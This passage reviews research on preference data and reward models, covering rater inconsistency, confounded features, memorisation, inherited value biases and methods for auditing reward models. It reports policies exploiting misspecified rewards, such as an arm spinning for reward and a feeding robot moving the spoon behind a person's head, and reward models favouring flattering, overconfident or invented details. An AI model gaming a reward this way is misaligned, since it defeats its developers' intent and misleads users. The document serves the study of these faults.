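Repeating a question is the simplest way to check whether an answer reflects a real opinion. One PRISM participant was shown the same exchange three times, with the user saying "Hello" and the chatbot offering to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a rating of 87 and later 54. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what comes to mind.

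The next analysis used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing the inconsistent raters should not shift the ratings in one direction.

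The filtered verdicts may still be wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Filtering may also remove people with a more permissive view along with people who have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They also accept that choosing between two concrete outputs can be easier than rating one against an abstract standard, which supports the robot-hand study's use of side-by-side videos. Still, raters seem likely to have non-attitudes about two nearly identical grasps, and showing a few pairs twice would reveal how common these are. This check would miss a rater who always takes "human-like" to mean "gentle", because that rater would answer consistently.

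Labels might also record how the rater was feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress during long annotation work can shift what people prefer. In their model, the reward model learns from an average over the raters' states:

P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, s) − r(A, s)))

Suppose rested raters choose A 75% of the time, and 60% of the labels come from tired raters. If tired raters simply guess, A still wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. If tired raters choose A only 30% of the time, A's share falls to 48% and the reward model learns the wrong order. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only reinforce that error. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not help much either, because the same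 conditions may shift their judgements in the same direction.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not demonstrate the effect. The effect would be hard to look for in existing data, which rarely include workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. A team collecting its own comparisons can easily record these details and repeat the same pairs at the start and end of a session.

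### Judging the decision instead of the result

Even a rested, consistent rater may answer a different question from the one that the training software assumes. The usual assumption for clips of behaviour is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour departs from good decisions, a quantity called regret. When actions have predictable results,

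regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that could still be earned from a given situation. Imagine a delivery van that loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, it drives two steps towards the destination. It loses 2 points and V(end) is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip, it drives two steps away. It also loses 2 points, but V(end) is −7 and its regret is 4. The sums of rewards are equal, yet hardly anyone would call the clips equally good. The difference can be more dramatic. A car that is about to hit a wall has lost nothing yet, whereas a car that has just escaped with a scrape has already paid for the scrape. The summed-reward assumption favours the first car.

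Judging results can also differ from judging decisions when chance is involved. If a lottery ticket wins, someone who judges results will prefer buying it, while someone who judges decisions will still consider the purchase a mistake. For uncertain outcomes, the full definition of regret therefore compares the expected value of each action with that of the best one available.

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game with rewards in dollars, then asking them to compare clips. Participants could answer "same" or "can't tell", and the team discarded the "can't tell" answers. In 1,812 judgements from 50 people, regret predicted the answers with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability assigned to the answer a person actually gave was about 57% under regret and 54%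 under summed reward, so even regret left most of the variation unexplained. Policies trained on rewards learned under the regret assumption also tended to perform better.

Nobody in that study judged human-likeness, but if raters of robot hands also judge decisions, a reward model trained on their labels may transfer poorly to new tasks. Whether a decision is good depends on the goal. Opening the fingers is right at the end of a throw but wrong while carrying a cup. Labels from throwing tasks would then partly reflect the goal of throwing, and a reward model that receives only finger angles and motor commands could wrongly apply that goal to other tasks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the underlying confusion. An action's advantage is how it compares with the best action available, and standard training treats labels based on advantage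 as if they described reward.

Researchers can change the assumption to fit the raters, or try to change how the raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in the delivery game. Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret moved people's answers towards whichever number they saw, although nobody told them to use it. A real project couldn't display these numbers because it doesn't know the true rewards, so this result only shows that people can be influenced. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also shifted their answers in the same game. When participants moved on to a different game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not. The team suspects fatigue, and notes that untrained people's answers were already closer to regret.

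The simplest method was to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers detectably towards summed reward. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people consider expected results did shift their answers significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

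The same experiment would be easy to run with robot hands. Three groups could watch identical videos. One would judge which hand looks more human, another which hand does the job more sensibly, and the third which hand they would rather work beside. If all three groups chose the same videos, the wording would hardly matter. If they didn't, a reward model trained on one group's answers would need a new test before anyone used it to support a claim about the other two questions.

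## What the reward model learns, and why the data leave it open

Even if the raters agree on what "human-like" means, answer consistently and can see everything that matters, their comparisons can leave open which property of a movement made them prefer it. Two behaviours usually differ in many ways at once, and any difference that correlates with the raters' choices will fit the data.

### Two features that always go together

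Suppose a reward model for robot hands uses only two features, smooth motion and bent fingers, and adds a fixed weight to the score for each one present. In the training videos, smooth hands always have bent fingers and jerky hands always have straight ones. People choose the smooth, bent hand 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the two weights must add up to 2, but the data do not determine how to divide that total between them.

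Now take a new object that needs smooth motion with straight fingers, such as a pane of glass resting on the hand. One policy handles it that way, and another moves jerkily with bent fingers. The prediction depends entirely on the division:

| Weight on smooth motion | Weight on bent fingers | Predicted preference for the smooth hand, training videos | Predicted preference for the smooth hand, new object |
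|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward models agree on every training pair and on any test pair from the same videos. More comparisons of the same kind would determine the sum more precisely but wouldn't show how it is divided. To determine the division, it would be enough to add a few videos of smooth hands with straight fingers.

Training does settle on a way to divide the 2 points between the two features, but people's preferences don't determine the split. If both weights start at zero and both features take the values 0 and 1, the weights grow together and end at 1 each. If the software happens to record bent fingers as 3 instead of 1, that weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by a number three times as large. Bent fingers then account for 1.8 of the 2 points, and the prediction for the new object drops from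 50% to 17%.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general measure of this problem, called connectivity. For any two scoring rules, it compares how much they disagree on the training comparisons with how much they disagree on the cases where the reward model will be used. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first amount to the second over all pairs of rules, and the paper's bound on the error is inversely proportional to it. In the example, the first and third rules agree on all the training videos but disagree about the pane of glass, so connectivity is zero and the bound puts no limit on the error, however many comparisons people make.

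The measure also helps explain results on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. Two datasets that focus on safety had low connectivity to the test data and reached 74% and 75% accuracy. A third had at least four times their connectivity and reached 78%, although its reward model separated good answers from bad ones by smaller margins than theirs did. UltraFeedback's own training data gave the highest accuracy, 82%, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to prove much.

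### The same problem on a robot arm

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated almost exactly this situation. A robot arm faces two cubes and should handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick one up. The researchers generated the preferences automatically, always favouring the larger cube, and then swapped the colours.

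A standard reward model that worked from camera images ranked 83% of picking pairs correctly with the familiar colours and 17% after the swap. On the pulling task, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Accuracy this far below 50% means the reward model was mostly following colour, as in the third row of the table. When a numerical description of the scene replaced the images, accuracy fell less on most tasks. It dropped from 98% to 54% on picking and hardly changed on pushing. As with the units in the example, the form of the input influenced which explanation the model learned. In a version with two tasks and numerical input, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard method.

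Mixing tasks helped more. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. After the swap, a single image-based reward model trained on all four ranked 53% of picking pairs and 59% of pulling pairs correctly, which is still poor but far better than 17% and 5%.

This is a reason to pool 17 robot-hand tasks, as Ding and colleagues did. If smoothness happens to correlate with finger posture in the throwing videos, that correlation may well disappear in the bottle-opening ones. But pooling cannot remove correlations that hold across all the tasks, and there are probably some, because every video shows the same hand under policies from the same training algorithm.

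### Accurate reward models that train useless policies

A reward model that relies on the wrong feature does limited harm while it only ranks other people's videos, but does more once a policy is trained on it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studied what happens in that training. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause of a preference. The paper uses "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model does well on test pairs but a policy trained on it does badly by the true standard.

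They used simulated tasks for which the true reward is known. To generate trajectories, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test pairs came from 60 other trajectories. They also trained new policies on the learned reward, with three runs per task.

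| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the policy that failed folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. It scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy that reached the target scored 3.4. The training algorithm did not cause the failure, since it produced behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

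The true reward in that task depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the effort used. The reward model also received distractor features, including the angles and speeds of the joints. In the training data, faster joints went along with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model put a small positive weight on speed. This weight had little effect within the training trajectories. But a spinning arm can move far faster than any arm in those trajectories, fast enough for the speed term to outweigh the rest of the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, the policy improved drastically.

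Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was a relevant one. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward reductions in the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling below zero after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head. A test set drawn from the same trajectories could not expose the mistake because it has almost no examples of the spoon behind the head.

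Policies did far worse when some labels were wrong than when all were correct, even though test accuracy stayed high. In this condition, the simulated raters chose at random with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong in the datasets the team checked. On the feeding task, the team also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, with zero meaning equivalent. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training trajectories (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that policies later produced (0.164 against 0.130).

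The result on missing information bears most directly on robot hands. In another set of feeding runs, a reward model that could observe the food led to 97% success, while one that could not led to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the view was sufficient for performing the task but not for learning the reward. Ding and colleagues' reward model similarly lacks information because it cannot observe the object. It may also have distractors, since it receives motor commands that the labellers could not see.

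These failure rates may not apply directly to robot hands. Ding and colleagues kept the ordinary task reward in the total, so a hand that ignored the object would lose most of its reward, and their reward model's output was bounded. On a simulated running task with a very simple true reward, Tien and colleagues found that the two larger sets of comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. Tien and colleagues also gathered most of their comparisons before training any policy on the learned reward. If people had seen the spinning arm and marked it down, the next reward model would presumably have stopped rewarding it.

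Ding and colleagues' repeated rounds of comparisons should have caught errors of this kind on the training tasks. But nobody labels a new task, so nobody corrects the score if the policy finds that task's equivalent of spinning. A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour may not make up for the missing labels. When Tien and colleagues tried one based on a learned estimate of familiarity, the policy exploited that estimate too and performed even worse.

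### What reward models memorise from real people

The preferences in these robot experiments came from software. The best evidence on reward models trained on real people's choices is about language. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two datasets of conversations with chatbots. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs, and the other, which they call Community, has 137,000.

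They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and all the pairs from one person stayed together. For every pair, they then compared the average probability that reward models trained on it gave to the person's real choice with the average from reward models that had not seen it. The difference is the pair's memorisation score. If the averages are 90% and 40%, the score is 0.5, and the reward models get that pair right only because they have seen it. If both are 90%, the reward models have learned a general rule that covers the pair. To find out what sort of pairs need memorising, the team described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added information about the users and the chatbots.

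Most pairs needed little memorising. Apart from how strongly the person had preferred one answer, the feature most closely associated with the reward models' performance in PRISM was which of 21 chatbots had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have picked it up from style. They did much worse on unseen pairs in which a person had preferred an answer from a generally unpopular chatbot. Favouring answers from popular chatbots is a fairly sensible shortcut, because people do like some chatbots better than others, but it doesn't help a reward model choose between two answers from the same chatbot, which it must do when it is used to train one.

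This shortcut is not available in Community, because all the answers in a comparison come from the same chatbot. On that dataset, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from the least educated group of users. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result. They conclude that the reward models had memorised traces of how the dataset was collected.

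The reward models also overgeneralised simple rules. On unseen pairs, they favoured answers that were longer, more complex, or did what the user asked. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the reward models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. A second analysis, which searched for features automatically rather than using a preset list, also found that pairs with very brief preferred answers were among the most memorised in PRISM. Something similar could happen with robot hands. If people usually prefer the slower hand, a reward model may learn "slower is better" and memorise the few throws where speed looked right. It would then apply the general rule to a new kind of throw.

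Training had its largest effect on pairs where the person strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because those pairs should be easy, and an ideal reward model would use its memory on the close ones. They suspect the cause is the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even when the model already ranks the answers correctly. For PRISM, their training also used the strength of each preference directly, which may be part of the reason.

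These associations do not prove what goes on inside a reward model. Longer answers may differ from shorter ones in ways that none of the 84 features describes. Each pair was also held out only five times, so the individual memorisation scores are noisy. The reward models were small, with about a billion parameters, although a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support to the finding about chatbot style. It tested five high-quality reward models and found that they too favoured the styles of particular language models, along with long, flattering and overconfident answers. A simple correction reduces some of these biases but not others.

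### The same data can teach different goals

When several rules fit the comparisons equally well, something other than the comparisons determines which one the reward model learns, and sometimes that is chance. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stands still. In the training data, agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there end up with calm water. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by stopping anywhere.

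The team repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. A method's performance depended mostly on how many of its five runs learned the wrong goal. On a task with lava to avoid, the standard method earned 8.7 on average with a standard deviation of 12.8, as expected from a mix of good runs and complete failures. The team's own method, which requests the most informative comparisons and sorts the results into one ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The team acknowledges that the statistical evidence that it beats the standard method is not particularly strong.

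Reward models for language vary in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with a shared base and the same training data gave the same answers very different scores. The paper also found that the models' scores differed by more than a constant offset, which would have been harmless because only the differences between a model's scores matter.

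Ding and colleagues' results come from a single line of reward models. Nobody knows whether a second line, trained on the same labels from a different seed, would score the egg and pen tasks the same way, though testing this would require no new human judgements.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model for language nearly always starts as a language model that was first pretrained to predict text, and it is not neutral even before it is trained on human judgements. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models agreed less when their base language models came from separate pretraining runs.

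In the two-feature example, training can leave part of the starting point unchanged. Suppose the weight on smooth motion starts at −1 instead of zero, and the weight on bent fingers starts at 1. Every training pair raises both weights by the same amount, so they end at 0 and 2. Their sum is now correct, but their difference is still 2, and the reward model predicts 12% for the pane of glass.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of pretraining in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave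 its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom".

This was part of a pattern across 54 versions of the question. Psychologists distinguish agency, which covers individual success, ability and freedom, from communion, which covers love, family and friendship. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher. The differences were of medium size. They reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a bias towards certain words. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

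They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. With other data, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to narrow it substantially, and even that many did not close the gap between these two and a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training had deliberately preserved some of the base models' abilities and may have preserved the base models' values too.

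The test uses mostly one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much these leanings affect the scores of ordinary replies. The leanings didn't come from people's comparisons, though neither is a mistake in itself. Few preference pairs are likely to set love against freedom, so which one the reward model favours depends largely on the pretrained model it started from. A reward model that starts from random weights doesn't inherit leanings this way. But if a robotics team builds one on a pretrained video or language model, to cover more tasks with fewer labels, the reward model will probably have leanings that none of its raters expressed.

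### Explicit and implicit reward models

Even with the same data and the same base model, what a reward model learns depends on how it computes the score. An explicit reward model adds one small layer to a language model. The layer takes the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a long list of numbers that largely reflects their meaning, and turns it into a score. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the words:

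r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

This expression, which is the KL penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' formula, is now used as the reward. An answer y scores well if training has made it more probable than it was in the starting model ρ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses this score.

Implicit reward models often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit ones. One proposed explanation is that their task is harder, since they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject this explanation. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model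 distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but produced no correct routes.

Their own explanation comes from working out what one training step does to the score of an answer that is not in the training data. For an explicit reward model with fixed representations h,

change in r(new) = η · g · h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where η is the step size, g is the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong choice, and the product of the representations measures how far they point the same way. The score rises if the new answer resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. The exact words matter only through the representation, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer rises with it.

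An implicit reward model scores an answer using the probabilities of its exact words. Suppose the chosen answer begins with "Yes" and a paraphrase begins with "Certainly". The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability away from alternatives such as "Certainly", which can lower the paraphrase's score. Likewise, making a rejected "No" less likely can make "Never" more likely.

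Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer certain wordings of agreement, and training had led them to rank disagreement above agreement in nearly all the paraphrases.

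With ordinary chat data and six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward models still usually did better than the implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They also separated good answers from bad ones by wider margins, which Razin and colleagues' other paper suggests makes a reward easier to learn from. But when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward models did as well or better.

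*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes another way for an implicit reward to go wrong. In a simple example, a policy has one adjustable setting, which raises the score of answer 1 and lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount, while answer 3 stays at zero. People like answer 2 best, then 1, then 3. If most of the comparisons are between 1 and 3, training raises answer 1, and answer 2 ends up with the lowest score. The choice of which pairs to compare can therefore reverse a preference that every rater shares, though the effect is unlikely to be this extreme in real language models, which have billions of settings.

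In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit reward model averaged 55%, while four explicit ones scored between 62% and 70%. The five models also differ in their training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to how they compute the score. Razin and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they changed only how the score was computed.

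## Testing the reward model before training with it

A developer can look for these faults before training any policy on the reward. The simplest test is to compare the reward model's rankings with human choices it was not trained on. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the comparisons, the same people supply both the training and the test data, so the reward model may do well partly because it has learned their individual tastes. The developer can avoid this by holding out every comparison from certain raters.

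### Agreement with new raters

Verhoeven and colleagues tested their reward models on people whose comparisons they had left out of training. The models agreed with these people on 63% of pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community. The team had trained the models for three passes over the data to study memorisation. After one pass, agreement was slightly higher, at 65% and 72%.

Whether 65% is good depends on how often people agree. Suppose 75% of people would choose A in every pair. A reward model that always ranks A first will agree with a new rater 75% of the time, and no reward model can do better. Two people picked at random will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). So an accuracy figure means little until several raters have judged the same pairs and somebody has measured their agreement.

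Disagreements can also come from raters' mistakes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model ranked 26% of them against the human choice, even though it had been trained on them. An earlier version, not yet trained on these pairs, disagreed with the human choice on 43%, and 8% of the pairs went from agreement to disagreement during training. Labels from GPT-4 Turbo matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed. Some of the human labels are therefore probably wrong. However, two language models can make the same mistakes, so somebody still has to read the disputed pairs.

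### Leaving out whole groups

A new rater may still be judging familiar kinds of behaviour. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a stricter test for language. The reward model is trained on one collection of preferences, then ranks pairs from other collections that were not used for training or tuning. Ranking unused pairs from the original collection tests whether the model learned the preferences recorded there, while ranking pairs from the other collections tests whether what it learned is still useful when the prompts, the style of the answers and the labelling procedure all change.

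Which group to leave out depends on what the developer wants to claim. For Ding and colleagues' robot hands, the options would include these:

| Left out of training | What good accuracy on it would support |
|---|---|
| Every judgement by one labeller | The reward model also predicts the choices of a similar person |
| Every comparison from one task | It can rank movements in a task that nobody has labelled |
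| Every comparison from the last round | It can rank the movements of policies that trained on its own earlier scores |

None of this would need new labels. The four rounds produced about 4,000 judgements, or roughly 235 for each of the 17 tasks. If accuracy on one omitted task were 70%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, and somewhat more after removing the "not sure" answers. Repeating the test with each task left out in turn would give a much more precise average and show which tasks the reward model handles worst.

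The team divided each attempt into overlapping eight-frame windows, so neighbouring windows share seven frames. Splitting these windows at random would put near-copies of training examples in the test set, and accuracy would look excellent even if the reward model had only memorised the attempts. The split has to keep all windows from an attempt together, and preferably all attempts by the same policy, since a policy tends to move in similar ways across attempts.

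The choice of test cases can also hide a fault completely. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found the high scores for needless refusals on a dataset that contained innocent questions, but not on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct.

Accuracy is an average over the cases someone thought to include, and there is a proof that no fixed test set can certify a correction. High accuracy also doesn't explain why the reward model ranks the pairs as it does.

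### Changing one property at a time

One way to test what a reward model rewards is to label the properties of many answers and calculate how the score varies with each. Revel and colleagues did this with 19 properties. After training, a harmless answer scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one with the same other labels. But this calculation holds constant only the labelled properties. If harmless answers also tend to be vaguer, and vagueness isn't labelled, some of the 2.09 points may be for vagueness.

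A counterfactual edit deals with this more directly by changing the property within a single answer. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the effect of a property A as

effect of A = average of [r(answer with A) − r(same answer without A)]

They call A a bias if this average is above zero and a judge prefers the version with A less than half the time. The second condition matters because a higher score is not a fault if people also like the property.

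In an invented example, a team suspects that its reward model overvalues friendly openings. It takes 200 answers, adds a friendly first sentence to each and scores both versions. The edited version scores higher in 150 pairs and lower in 50. The sign test gives (150 − 50)/√200 = 7.1, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Among answers of this kind, the share that score higher with the friendly sentence is probably between 69% and 81%.

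The team now knows that this edit usually raises the score, but not whether friendliness is the reason, because the edited answers are also longer. A control edit that adds an equally long but neutral sentence would help. If that edit raises the score in 145 pairs, length could explain nearly the whole result.

The count also doesn't measure the size of the change. If the 150 answers gained 0.05 points each and the other 50 lost 0.5, the friendly versions would score about 0.09 points lower on average. The reward model may also be right to prefer the friendly versions. If raters who compare the same pairs also choose the friendly version three times out of four, the preference doesn't need correcting.

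The result also might not hold for other prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting habits on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Across a broad mix of prompts, only bold text raised the score. When users asked for a how-to guide, lists also raised it strongly.

The editing can also go wrong, because the language model that usually does the rewriting may improve something other than the feature being tested. Wang and colleagues put both versions through the rewriter so that its style affects both, and they repeat the test with rewriters from three companies. This makes it less likely that one rewriter's tendencies explain the result, though all three might change length in the same way.

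### Testing a reason in both directions

An edit test needs a suspected property. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest such properties and then tested its suggestions. They started with two answers to the same prompt, both scored by the reward model.

1. The explainer proposes reasons for the gap between the scores. Each reason has to name one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove.
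2. Another language model checks that the behaviour is clear in the higher-scoring answer and weak or absent in the other, and marks the phrases that show it.
3. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the losing answer and removes it from the winner. It leaves everything else alone as far as possible, including mistakes.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers.
5. The reason passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

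One of their examples asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The open reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to an answer with step-by-step working and 2.4 to one that only stated a result. Adding working to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the working from the first lowered its score by 3.6, so showing working passed the test as a reason for the higher score. The correct value is −1, but one original answer gives 24 and the other 4. At least on this pair, the reward model gave points for showing working even though the working was faulty.

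Testing in both directions rules out the possibility that any rewriting raises the score, since removing the steps has to lower it. But the reward model could still be responding to length, because adding the steps makes one answer longer and removing them makes the other shorter. A reward model that only counted words would pass the same test.

He and colleagues used the results to improve the explainer. They first trained it to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then to prefer its own reasons that had passed over those that had failed. On new pairs, 38% to 48% of its reasons passed both ways, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. More than half of the explainer's reasons failed, which is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds right. Some of the others probably passed by chance, because any change in the right direction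 counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the reasons would pass.

To look for biases, the team took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. It kept a reason only if the reason passed both ways and the reward model had ranked that pair against the human choice. A language model then merged the surviving reasons into six biases:

- padding that repeats the same content at greater length
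- formal or technical wording that makes an ordinary answer seem expert
- restating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics that the user did not ask about
- more assertive wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence of 80–90%, that make an answer seem more credible

All six biases are plausible. But the evidence could come only from pairs on which the reward model and the human disagreed, so each bias may be based on only a few examples, some of which may be labelling errors. The list doesn't show how often each bias affects a score, and it is best used to choose properties for larger edit tests.

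### Searching for properties nobody suspected

Some properties would never occur to anyone listing what to test for. Examples include the goblins that OpenAI's audit traced to a personality reward and the triple spaces between words that Wang and colleagues found.

Their search begins by having the reward model score answers from several language models. For each prompt, a language model reads the answers and their scores and suggests properties that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention that the aim is to find biases, since it might then repeat the familiar ones. An edit test measures how each property affects the ratings given by the reward model and by a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search keeps the properties that the reward model scores highly and the judge marks down, asks for variations on them, and tests those.

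The triple spaces came out of this process. One sampled answer contained a typing error, which led to the suggestion "minor spelling or typographical errors". These errors lowered the score, as did repeated words, but a later variation, extra spacing, raised it. A search that stopped after the first suggestions would have missed this.

The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. These candidates had already passed several filters, and on new prompts ten of them (59%) had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge, in the directions that define a bias. One candidate, an invented quotation from an official, led the team to test a broader property. When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts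 that people would choose the version with the added details 92% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

The evidence that people dislike these properties is indirect, because the judge is a language model and the team checked the candidates by hand but recruited no raters. That hardly matters for invented facts and triple spaces, but it matters a good deal for properties such as suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional. The search also misses some properties. When the team planted known biases in a reward model, the first step found them most often if a fair share of the sampled answers had the property and a fair share lacked it. A property that almost never appears in the samples is easy to miss, and further training could make it common.

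Other researchers search the preference data instead. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other to describe how the two answers in a pair differ. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second language model checks the description against 300 further pairs. Finally, the team calculates how well each feature predicts people's choices, holding answer length constant.

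Across seven datasets, these few features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60% of cases, at least one active feature matched a rater's written explanation, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features.

The method shows which preferences a dataset can teach, as well as which ones it does. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality. The method can also expose misleading lessons in the data. In the Community data, an answer that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Most of these raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, and after reading the examples, the team thought these answers more likely lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability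 where they are relevant.

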